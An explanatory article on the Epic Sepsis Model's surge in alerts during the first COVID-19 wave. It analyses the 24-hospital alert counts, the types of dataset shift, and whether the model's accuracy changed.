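# The Epic Sepsis Model during the COVID-19 surge: rising alerts, dataset shift and the decision to pause

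## The Epic Sepsis Model and dataset shift

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), part of Epic Systems' hospital record software, estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimated risk reaches a set level. In spring 2020, as COVID-19 patients arrived in American hospitals, the alerts became much more frequent. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose 43% across the 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients than before. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine titled *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial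 Intelligence*, called the Michigan alerts spurious and attributed them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Neither group published a measurement of the model's accuracy in those weeks.

### Sepsis and why hospitals screen for it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection, bacterial or viral, damages its own organs. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings* gives estimates of about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. In the United States, one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to a federal figure that Malcom cites in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, so the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines strongly recommend that hospitals screen at-risk patients. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized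 adult patients* notes that the guidelines don't specify how. Hospitals also have another reason to screen, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

Screening for sepsis is hard because medicine has no validated reference test for it, as Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) note in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. Fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing accompany many illnesses. Researchers therefore label cases afterwards, from the medical record. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used the current clinical definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a rise of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score close in time to a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected when a patient had both a body-fluid culture and antibiotics,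 so their labels depend partly on what doctors did.

Hospitals previously screened for sepsis with the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) criteria, a short checklist covering temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells. T. Scott Isbell of Saint Louis University Hospital told Aquino (2019) that almost everyone who came to his hospital met the criteria. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) acknowledges that women in labour can meet them too. Epic offered its model as a way to find more of the right patients with fewer alerts.

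### How the model works

Epic built the ESM from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of statistical model. Each input $x_i$, say a heart rate, has a weight $w_i$. The model multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products to a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

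"Penalized" means that the fitting procedure adds a penalty for large weights, which stops the model from relying too heavily on chance patterns in the development data. The weights do not change after fitting. In a plain model of this type, a temperature of 39 °C adds the same amount to the sum whatever caused the fever.

The model has more than 40 input features in six groups. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) lists the groups as demographics, vital signs, recent laboratory results, diagnoses of chronic illness, medication orders, and active drains, airways or wounds. According to Isbell, the laboratory results are mostly blood counts plus a few chemical measures such as creatinine, the chronic illnesses include heart failure and diabetes, and the drains and lines include feeding tubes and ordinary intravenous lines. He was surprised that the inputs did not include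 lactate, a blood measure that doctors often check when they suspect sepsis.

Some of these inputs, such as temperature, come from the patient's body, while others, such as medication orders and intravenous lines, also record decisions by staff. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), some of the information therefore reaches the model only when clinicians already suspect sepsis. Consistent with this, Bennett and colleagues found that at five Colorado hospitals the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Wong and colleagues (2026) list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for the first version's weak results.

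The output is a whole number from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, the Michigan physician who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee and co-wrote both 2021 accounts of the surge, explained it to Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, as the percentage chance that the patient develops sepsis in the next six hours. The software normally recalculates it every 15 minutes, which makes 96 scores per patient per day. (Colorado's ran about every two hours in 2017.)

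Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, the score at or above which the software notifies someone. Michigan used 6 on its inpatient wards, Saint Louis used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on inpatient wards, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. A lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. According to Epic's own figures, as Isbell reported them, 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50% at 40.

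With thresholds this low, a small increase in estimated risk can trigger an alert for an ordinary patient. Taken at face value, a score of 3 means odds of sepsis of about 0.031, and a score of 6 means odds of about 0.064. Anything that slightly more than doubles the odds, perhaps a fever together with faster breathing, would raise a patient's score from 3 to the alert threshold of 6.

Hospitals differ in what they show staff when that happens. In Saint Louis, a pop-up warned of a risk of sepsis and asked the clinician to open a set of standard orders if the symptoms fitted. The clinician could also answer that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way. Staff there responded to roughly 50 to 60% of alerts within half an hour.

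Hospitals using the model could see much of how it worked. Epic told Fierce Healthcare, for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that administrators have the full formula and the inputs on their own systems, and that customers can read accuracy figures and training details on Epic's website. Epic also says that clinicians can hover over the score to see what went into it, and that it gives every health system a utility for checking the model on its own patients. These statements date from 2021, but Saint Louis already had a tool for trying out thresholds in 2019. A hospital could change the threshold, choose which wards the model covered, and switch the alerts off.

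Hospitals could not refit the model's weights on their own records until ESMv2, the 2022 revision. Independent evidence was also scarce. The Colorado study had an Epic employee among its authors, and the Michigan researchers did not publish what they described as the first independent validation until June 2021. When the surge came, a hospital that wanted to know how well the ESM worked had to rely on Epic's figures or do its own analysis.

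### How accurate it was before the pandemic

Debates about the model often use four measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that concern patients who have or develop sepsis, and it is the measure that matters most to the nurses who answer them. These three depend on the alert threshold, unlike the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Some press reports misread an AUC of 0.63 as meaning that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

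The Michigan baseline comes from about 38,500 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare, citing the paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 18% of patients and missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, PPV 12%).

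These figures are consistent with one another. In 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involve sepsis, and the model flags 22 of those. It also flags about 159 of the other 934, so 22 of its 181 alerts are correct, or roughly one in eight.

Epic objected that Michigan's threshold suited a rapid-response team screening broadly, and that a higher one would have spared ward staff many false alarms. That is a fair point about the PPV, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's numbers is better explained by a difference in what the two sides were predicting. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about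 the definition. The Colorado result loosely supports him, since Bennett and colleagues got an AUC of 0.73 when they used billing codes to define sepsis.

The researchers and Epic described the model's benefit differently. The researchers stressed that it caught only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model would likely have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, these appear to be the same patients.

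The 18% baseline can't be compared directly with the surge study's daily alert rate. The 18% covers whole hospital stays, while the daily rate is the share of patients in hospital on a given day who set off an alert, counting at most one alert per patient. Michigan's results also don't represent all health systems. When Wong and colleagues ran the original model silently at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

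### Three kinds of dataset shift

The ESM estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that a patient develops sepsis ($y$) given the measurements the model reads ($x$). Epic developed the model at three health systems before 2018. Several things can change once the model is in use.

In **covariate shift**, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. The hospital sees a different mix of patients, but a patient with given readings has the same risk as before. Finlayson and colleagues mention an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area. Its new patients may be older or have more chronic illness, and this is covariate shift if the same readings indicate the same risk in them as in the existing patients. The alert rate can rise steeply even though each score still corresponds to the same risk. However, a fitted model only approximates $P(y \mid x)$, and usually does so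 worst for the kinds of patients who were rare in the development data.

**Label shift** is a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x \mid y)$ fixed. The condition becomes more or less common, while patients who have it, and patients who don't, look as they did. Influenza in winter is the natural hospital example. A model that predicts flu from symptoms meets many more cases in January, and each case looks much like one in October. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all hold steady. However, $P(y \mid x)$ does move, because by Bayes' rule the odds of disease equal the strength of the evidence times the prior odds:

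$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

If sepsis at Michigan had doubled in this way, from 66 to 132 per thousand hospitalizations, a patient whose true risk had been 3% would now have a risk of about 6%, but the model, with its constant unchanged, would still give the old score. Adding one number to $b$ would correct this. It is the simplest form of recalibration, which means adjusting a model's output or threshold to current local data without rebuilding it. With sensitivity at 33% and specificity at 83%, the PPV would climb from 12% to about 23%. Alerts would rise only from about 181 to 191 per thousand hospitalizations, because the model separates patients with and without sepsis so weakly.

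**Concept shift** means that $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes, in the pure case with $P(x)$ fixed. The same measurements come to mean a different risk. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* has a clear hospital example in troponin, a protein that doctors look for in the blood after a suspected heart attack. Older tests came back positive almost only when the patient was having one. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other conditions, so "detectable troponin" no longer carries the risk it used to. Adding a constant won't repair a model that relies on the old meaning; someone has to learn the weight again. (In practice the newer tests also produce more positives, so $P(x)$ moves as well.)

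Most real dataset shifts combine several kinds of change. Yang and colleagues rebuilt sepsis models from Epic's list of inputs, trained them on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 2008–2010, and tested them on later years. By 2017–2019 the AUC of their logistic regression had fallen from 0.706 to 0.626, and that of a small neural network from 0.729 to 0.525. The hospital's change of diagnosis coding system in October 2015 caused most of the network's decline, which was only 0.045 when they retrained it without the codes. The logistic regression lost 0.08 with or without them. A comparison model that used only vital signs and age declined less, from 0.687 to 0.640. These models were replicas, so their figures don't transfer to Epic's product, but the results suggest that a model that uses more of the medical record is more exposed to changes in how staff keep it.

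The ESM computes its score from $x$ alone, so with fixed weights and a fixed threshold the alert rate depends only on $P(x)$. A jump in alerts per patient therefore means that the distribution of measurements going into the model has changed. To learn whether the risk of sepsis for given measurements has also changed, and with it the accuracy of the alerts, a hospital needs to know which flagged patients turned out to have sepsis.

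## The rise in alerts at 24 hospitals

The alert counts come from a research letter that Wong and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in November 2021, about nineteen months after Michigan paused its alerts. They wanted to know whether the nurses' complaints at Michigan matched a real rise in alerts, and how much alert volume varied between hospitals. None of the seven authors disclosed a tie to Epic. The company declined to comment on the findings, Jercich reported in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

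### How the researchers counted alerts

The 24 hospitals belong to four health systems: the University of Michigan, New York University (NYU) Langone Health, Mass General Brigham in Boston, and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. The scores cover the 25 weeks from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. The software calculated them prospectively, using only the data in the record at the time, whereas scores calculated afterwards could include results entered later.

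COVID-19 reached the hospitals on different dates, so the researchers aligned each hospital's data on its first case and called that week day 0. Averaging by calendar date would have mixed hospitals already in the surge with hospitals it had not yet reached. But some changes came to every hospital at about the same time, such as the recommendations to defer elective procedures around the middle of March (Nguyen, Benigno and colleagues, 2022, *Pandemic-related declines in hospitalization for non-COVID-19-related illness in the United States*). Aligning on the first case blurs those changes, though probably only a little. The last row of the published table covers days 35 to 41 and the data stop on 25 April, so a hospital in that row had its first case no later than the week of 15 March.

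The count uses a threshold of 6 and includes at most one alert per patient per day, so it measures how many patients reached 6 at some point each day, not how many messages nurses received. A hospital with a threshold of 5 would have had more alerts than this count includes. If Michigan's scores kept running to 25 April, as the letter's dates imply, its later "alerts" may have reached nobody.

The main text defines the census only as the total number of patients. The missing detail matters because a count of everyone who spent part of the day in hospital would include many more short-stay surgical patients than a count at midnight, and the number of those patients fell sharply in March.

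### The weekly figures

The table reproduces the weekly figures from Wong and colleagues. They rounded the alert rate to whole percentages; the rates below are calculated from their counts to one decimal place. Each row gives daily averages for the week starting on the date shown.

| Days after first COVID-19 case | Census | Alerts per day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 | 10,302 | 881 | 8.6% |
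| −49 | 10,105 | 863 | 8.5% |
| −42 | 10,183 | 899 | 8.8% |
| −35 | 10,364 | 936 | 9.0% |
| −28 | 10,245 | 983 | 9.6% |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| −14 | 10,001 | 956 | 9.6% |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

The main result compares the week starting on day −21 with the week starting on day 21. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the census fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, so the alert rate more than doubled.

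The letter describes the 43% increase as a comparison of "the 3 weeks before and after the first case", which sounds like a comparison of three-week averages. Trade journalists understandably read it that way. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports a 43% increase in alerts in the three weeks after the first case. But the three-week average rose by less than 3%, from 934 alerts a day in the three weeks before the first case to 958 in the three weeks from day 0. Most of the increase came in the fourth week and later.

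The 43% rise, if anything, understates the surge. Two weeks after the week it covers, alerts reached 1,504 a day, about 58% above the same baseline. They were still rising slowly when the data ended, so the peak is unknown. The baseline week also had slightly more alerts than usual. The hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day over the eight weeks before day 0, and against that average the two rises are 48% and 63%.

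Those eight weeks are the main evidence that something new happened. Alerts varied between 863 and 983 a day, with no trend that would have brought them near 1,363. The letter has no comparison group of hospitals without COVID-19 and no figures for the previous spring, but an ordinary seasonal swing would hardly raise alerts by 31% in one week, as happened between day 14 and day 21.

The census dropped first, by about 3,000 patients between day 0 and day 14. For the first half of that drop, the number of alerts didn't change, so the alert rate went up because there were fewer patients. Between day 14 and day 21, the census fell by only another 3%, while the number of alerts rose sharply.

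### How much departing patients can explain

The number of alerts is the census multiplied by the alert rate, so the headline change splits into two factors:

$$\frac{1363}{953} = \frac{6634}{10159} \times \frac{0.2055}{0.0938} \approx 0.653 \times 2.19 \approx 1.43$$

At the old rate of alerts per patient, the smaller census would have produced about 622 alerts a day. The hospitals had 741 more than that.

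Some of this excess can arise without any change in the patients. When a hospital cancels elective surgery, it loses people who are mostly well, so its alert rate rises even if the remaining patients' scores are unchanged. But even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the census would have set off an alert, their absence would raise the rate only to 14.4% (953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients). Losing patients cannot add alerts, so the other 410 alerts a day, which take the rate from 14.4% to 20.5%, must come from changes in the patients or in the measurements.

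The same calculation for each week after the first case shows when departures stopped being a sufficient explanation:

| Days after first case | Alerts expected at the old rate | Actual alerts | Alerts that departures cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 806 | 911 | 0 |
| 14 | 644 | 1,042 | 89 |
| 21 | 622 | 1,363 | 410 |
| 28 | 607 | 1,478 | 525 |
| 35 | 613 | 1,504 | 551 |

Up to day 13, the fall in the number of hospital patients could explain the whole change. By day 35, at least 551 of the 1,504 alerts, more than a third, must have had some other cause.

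This calculation assumes that the hospitals counted the census the same way throughout, that every row covers the same 24 hospitals, and that nobody changed the model or the way it received data in the meantime. The letter mentions no such change. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals would otherwise have had 953 alerts. With that baseline, the unexplained part at day 21 is 410 alerts. It is 380 with the busiest week before the first case (983) as the baseline and 500 with the quietest (863).

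"Departing" is also a loose word here. Few patients stay in hospital for six weeks, so most of the people in the census on day 21 were not there on day −21. The word refers to kinds of patient, such as those having a knee replacement or a planned heart procedure. The 14.4% figure rests on the assumption that the kinds of patient who used to set off alerts kept arriving in the same numbers and stayed as long as before.

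The 410 extra alerts per day could have arisen in several ways. New patients, with or without COVID-19, may have had worse readings. Patients may have stayed longer, and since the letter counts alerts per day, someone who scores above 6 for ten days contributes ten alerts. Staff may also have measured patients more often or ordered more for them. A nurse who takes a temperature every two hours instead of every eight catches more fever spikes, which raises the patient's top score for the day even if the patient is no sicker. The letter has no breakdown by ward, diagnosis or model input, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

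The paper also does not report how many of the patients had COVID-19. That number would help a good deal, but any estimate of the COVID-19 patients' alert rate would still depend heavily on who else was in the hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 of the 6,634 patients had COVID-19. If the other 4,634 set off alerts at the old rate, they produced 435, and the COVID-19 patients produced the remaining 928, an alert rate of 46%. If the other patients instead still produced all 953 of the old alerts, the COVID-19 patients produced 410, a rate of 20.5%.

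### Which patients stayed away

Data from other studies suggest that the extreme assumption is wrong, and that 410 is therefore too low. Hospitals lost seriously ill patients as well as many elective ones. Tumolo's *Dramatic Drop in US Hospital Admissions Occurred in Early Pandemic Months* reports a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study of more than 700 hospitals, in which same-day surgery admissions were 73.3% lower in April 2020 than in April 2019. How many such patients the 24 hospitals' census included depends on how the hospitals counted.

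Nguyen and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, found that monthly admissions at 286 American hospitals fell 21% between March and April 2020. The drop was largest among patients aged 65 and over, at 28%, compared with 15% among those aged 18 to 49. Admissions fell in 20 of 25 diagnostic categories, including those that contain heart attacks, strokes and pancreatitis. Admissions for childbirth and newborns held steady, and respiratory admissions did not fall. One would not expect older patients with acute illnesses to have the lowest sepsis scores.

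More direct evidence comes from NYU Langone, one of the four systems in the alert study. *Hospitalizations for Chronic Disease and Acute Conditions in the Time of COVID-19* (Blecker, Jones and colleagues, 2020) counted admissions for conditions other than COVID-19 at four NYU Langone hospitals. According to CIDRAP's *Non-COVID hospital visits down amid COVID-19 pandemic*, these admissions fell 58%, from a usual 584.5 a week to 247.0 at the peak of the first wave. Admissions for septicemia, or blood infection, fell 50%, from 51.1 to 25.3 a week. Septicemia's share of these admissions therefore rose only slightly, from 8.7% before the pandemic to 10.2% at the peak.

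If something similar held for alerts across the 24 hospitals, the kinds of patient seen before the pandemic were producing far fewer than 953 alerts a day by day 21, perhaps nearer the 622 that a proportional fall implies. The part of the rise that needs another explanation would then be closer to 741 alerts a day than to 410. It seems fairly safe to say that this part was larger than 410, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure, since septicemia admissions are a poor stand-in for alerts (most patients who set off an alert at Michigan before the pandemic did not have sepsis) and New York was hit unusually hard.

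Wong and colleagues write that the cancellation of elective surgery and the higher average acuity of the remaining patients (how sick they were) can explain the increase in the alert rate. Cancellation alone accounts for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points, so higher acuity would have to account for the rest, but their letter includes no measure of it. They cite an earlier study of the first wave in which more than a quarter of hospitalized patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died. This makes higher acuity very plausible but doesn't show how many alerts it produced.

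Singh told Piatek that alerts may have risen because first-wave patients were in more critical condition than elective surgery patients, or because dataset shift had made the model perform worse. These explanations overlap, since an influx of sicker patients is itself a dataset shift, whether or not the model also became less accurate.

### Large and small hospitals

The letter plots a line for each hospital, shaded by number of beds. The alert rate generally rose at the larger hospitals. The smaller ones varied much more, and the letter gives no figures for them and no reason for the difference.

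Chance surely explains some of the variation between hospitals. A hospital with 100 patients and an alert rate of 9.4% expects about nine alerts a day, and random variation alone would often make that six or twelve. A hospital with 1,000 patients expects 94, and the typical random swing is about a tenth of that instead of about a third. Some small hospitals may also have cancelled surgery and then received few COVID-19 patients, or sent their sickest patients to larger centres, so their alert rates could have stayed flat or fallen. The published data don't test this.

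The pooled table adds up patients, so large hospitals dominate it. A manager at a 60-bed hospital could not have inferred from the 43% what would happen there. The pooled figure also can't show what happened at Michigan, because the letter's text and table give no separate count for that hospital. They do show that Michigan's pause came during a rise across the pooled hospitals. That timing supports the nurses' account but doesn't measure how many alerts they received.

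### The burden on staff

Fierce Healthcare's headline said the algorithm "may have caused alert fatigue", meaning that staff pay less attention to alerts because there are too many. This is a reasonable worry, but the 24-hospital study has no data on how staff responded to alerts, and Singh told Piatek that it "does not quantify alert fatigue". A response rate like the one from Saint Louis, calculated for each week of spring 2020, would have shown whether staff were paying less attention.

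The alert rate doesn't account for staffing. A nurse with five patients would have one of them set off an alert about every second day at the old rate, and about once a day at the day-21 rate. Singh said the nurses at Michigan reported levels that "felt untenable", even though this average sounds manageable. The one-alert-per-day rule hides repeat alerts, and the average hides wards where COVID-19 patients were concentrated and most beds may have been alerting at once. An extra alert also takes more work when the nurse has to put on protective equipment to answer it. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

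The letter also has no data on which patients developed sepsis, so the additional alerts could have been mostly right or mostly wrong.

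## How COVID-19 changed the data the model read

No one has reported a change to the ESM's weights in spring 2020, so the additional alerts must have come from changes in its inputs. COVID-19 patients had fevers and breathed fast, and staff treated them with drugs and breathing tubes. Many patients with unremarkable readings stayed away from hospitals. Each of these changes could raise the alert rate, but no published study measures how much each one contributed. The published studies don't give the model's weights either, so the effect of any one input has to be inferred from patient data.

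### The inputs, group by group

Vital signs probably changed the most. *Empiric Antibacterial Therapy and Community-Onset Bacterial Co-infection in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Vaughn, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the records of 1,705 patients at 38 Michigan hospitals. In their first two days in hospital, 73.9% of these patients had at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an abnormal white cell count. These are the SIRS criteria, the checklist that the ESM was supposed to improve on. The ESM adds up the contributions of its inputs, so a fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing each raise a patient's score, even if a single infection caused all three.

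Laboratory results probably changed less, and some may have held scores down. Bacterial infections often raise the white cell count, but COVID-19 mostly didn't. In the Michigan cohort, the median of the highest count in the first two days was 6.8, and three quarters of patients had a highest count of 9.2 or less, below the cutoff of 12 for a high count. *Bacterial coinfections with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Huang, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) reported on 277 patients in Los Angeles. The count was high in 23.9% of those who received early antibiotics and 5.9% of the rest, while fever was common in both groups (59.3% and 41.2%). Other results would have raised the scores of the sickest patients. In Michigan, 28.2% of the cohort had at least two of the four signs plus evidence of organ dysfunction, such as a low platelet count or high creatinine. More frequent blood tests would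 also have given the model more chances to detect an abnormal value, though there are no figures on how often staff drew blood.

The pandemic changed what some medication orders indicated about a patient. Before it, an antibiotic order for a feverish patient usually meant that a clinician suspected a bacterial infection. In March 2020, clinicians often ordered antibiotics while waiting for a COVID-19 test result. Vaughn and colleagues found that 56.6% of patients received antibiotics within two days of admission. That figure fell from 66.7% in March to 46.7% in April, while the share of tests that came back within a day rose from 54.2% to 85.2%. When a positive result arrived during the stay, clinicians stopped antibiotics within a day in just over half of cases. Antibiotic use also ranged from 27% to 84% across hospitals, so patients with the same illness could have received different scores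 depending on local prescribing habits.

That doesn't show that antibiotic orders rose overall, because surgical patients often receive preventive antibiotics and their numbers on the wards were falling. A hospital would need its own antibiotic figures for all inpatients, before and during the surge, to know whether this input rose or fell.

The group that contains drains, airways and wounds has the same problem. In the Michigan cohort, 6.8% of patients were on a ventilator within two days. *Bacterial and viral co-infections in patients with severe SARS-CoV-2 pneumonia* describes a French intensive care unit where 83 of 92 COVID-19 patients needed one. Ventilated patients tend to stay for a long time and could set off an alert every day. A ventilator also affects the breathing rate, because staff set a minimum rate on the machine. But cancelled operations would have lowered other inputs in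 the same group, because surgery leaves drains and wounds.

Changes in demographics and chronic illnesses are harder to assess. The Michigan patients had a median age of 65, 48% were women, and 26% had moderate or severe chronic kidney disease, but there are no matching figures for the patients they replaced. Admissions fell most among people aged 65 and over, so the hospital population may not have become older. Because a diagnosis such as diabetes stays in a patient's record for years, these inputs should have changed only as the mix of patients changed.

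### Did a fever come to mean something else?

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, gives two explanations for the Michigan alerts. The first is a change in patients' demographic characteristics, which alone would be covariate shift. The second is that dataset shift had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is concept shift. The letter includes no data for either explanation.

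COVID-19 could make fever a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis without changing how bacteria cause fevers. Epic built the ESM before COVID-19 existed, so the model had no input for a positive COVID-19 test. A patient with the virus and a patient with a bacterial infection could have identical inputs. If many feverish patients have the virus and few of those also have a bacterial infection, the share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls, even though nothing changes for patients without the virus.

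In the Michigan cohort, Vaughn and colleagues found a confirmed bacterial infection in the first three days in only 59 of the 1,705 patients, or 3.5%. Even if all 59 were among the 1,260 patients with at least two of the four signs, only 4.7% of that group would have had a confirmed infection. Procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors use to look for bacterial infection, hardly helped, since only 9.3% of patients with a raised level had a confirmed bacterial infection.

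Confirmed infections are an undercount, however. Only 7.7% of the patients had a respiratory culture, compared with 32.3% in an earlier study of pneumonia patients at Michigan hospitals. Doctors may have avoided taking samples for fear of spreading the virus, and few patients coughed up anything to test. *Low frequency of community-acquired bacterial co-infection in patients hospitalized for COVID-19* partly avoids this problem, because its reviewers also considered scans, symptoms and blood markers. Of 281 patients, they judged a bacterial co-infection probable in 1.1% and possible in another 12.4%. Even so, 81% of the patients received antibiotics within three days.

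Reported rates of positive bacterial cultures were higher in Massachusetts. *Trends in antibiotic utilization for patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2024) covers five hospitals of Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the alert study, from March 2020 to November 2022. Around admission, 15.0% of COVID-19 patients with organ dysfunction and 6.3% of those without it had a positive bacterial culture, counting urine cultures. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, which covers the same 431,017 hospitalizations, reports positive blood cultures in 3.1% of patients with sepsis and COVID-19.

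All of these figures describe patients in their first days in hospital, but the ESM kept scoring patients for as long as they stayed. According to the review *Viral and Bacterial Co-Infections in the Lungs*, one meta-analysis found bacterial infection in 3.5% of COVID-19 patients at the outset and a secondary bacterial infection in 14.3%. In the French intensive care unit, 26 of the 92 patients (28%) already had a bacterial co-infection when they arrived. *Bacterial co-infection and antibiotic stewardship in patients with COVID-19* pools dozens of studies and finds rates of 12% overall and 23% among the critically ill, but the studies' results vary so much that these averages mean little. Some of the studies also counted infections caught in hospital.

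The fever claim is well supported for patients newly admitted to ordinary wards, but less so for patients who had spent two weeks on a ventilator. These ventilated patients probably made up a growing share of inpatients as the surge went on.

The size of the change is unknown because none of these studies gives the comparable figure from before the pandemic. Suppose that 20% of feverish inpatients had a bacterial infection in 2019, and that 5% of feverish COVID-19 patients had one. The overall share would fall to 12.5% if COVID-19 patients made up half of all feverish inpatients, and to 6.5% if they made up 90%. The letter doesn't include the figures needed to judge whether "fundamentally" is the right word. Its claim also covers only bacterial sepsis, although COVID-19 can cause sepsis by itself.

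### A worked example

A small invented model shows why the type of shift matters. It has two inputs, and its numbers are not Epic's:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.6 + 1.1 \times \text{fever} + 1.1 \times \text{fast breathing}$$

Each input is 1 if the patient has the sign and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1.0% for a patient with neither sign, 2.9% for a patient with one and 8.3% for a patient with both. The alert threshold is 6%, so only patients with both signs set off an alert. The table shows an invented mix of 1,000 patients before and during a surge.

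| Signs | Model's risk | Patients before | Patients during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 800 | 600 |
| One | 2.9% | 170 | 250 |
| Both | 8.3% | 30 | 150 |

Suppose first that the shift is purely covariate, so the risks in the table remain correct. Alerts per 1,000 patients rise fivefold, from 30 to 150, although the model is exactly as accurate for any given patient as before. About one alert in 12 is correct in both periods, but nurses have to handle about 137 false alarms instead of about 27. Sepsis cases also rise, from about 15 to about 26 per 1,000 patients, because there are more high-risk patients. Sensitivity triples, from 16% to 48%, because a larger share of the patients with sepsis now have both signs.

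Now suppose that 120 of the 150 patients with both signs have COVID-19 and a true bacterial sepsis risk of 2%, while the other 30 still have a risk of 8.3%. Together they produce about five cases instead of 12, an average risk of 3.3%. The model still assigns each patient a risk of 8.3%, and only one alert in 31 is correct.

Both versions produce the same 150 alerts, which is why the 24-hospital counts can't tell them apart. They differ in the outcomes.

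The model is also harder to repair in the second version. Refitting it with the same two inputs would give patients with both signs the average risk of 3.3%, which is below the threshold. This would stop the false alarms, but also the alerts for the 30 patients whose risk is still 8.3%. The model needs a third input, a positive COVID-19 test, with a weight of about −1.5. In March 2020, nearly half of the Michigan test results took longer than a day, so that input would often have been missing when it was needed.

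The model could also have underestimated the risk of the 120 COVID-19 patients. If the outcome includes sepsis caused by the virus, their true risk might have been well above 8.3%, even though nurses were complaining about too many alerts.

### An earlier test on intensive-care records

Yang and colleagues, a team from MIT and the news site STAT, show more fully which inputs become less useful for prediction over time, though their records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients end in 2019. Their models used 24 hours of data, ending six hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, six hours before a random time. The table gives the AUC in each period for models trained only on 2008–2010 data.

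| Model and inputs | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic-like inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Neural network, vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-like inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
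| Logistic regression, vital signs and age | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The network with Epic-like inputs was stable until the hospital adopted new diagnosis codes, which were not in the network's training data and which it could not use. Diagnosis codes added little to its performance even when the researchers trained and tested it on a mixture of all years. It scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them.

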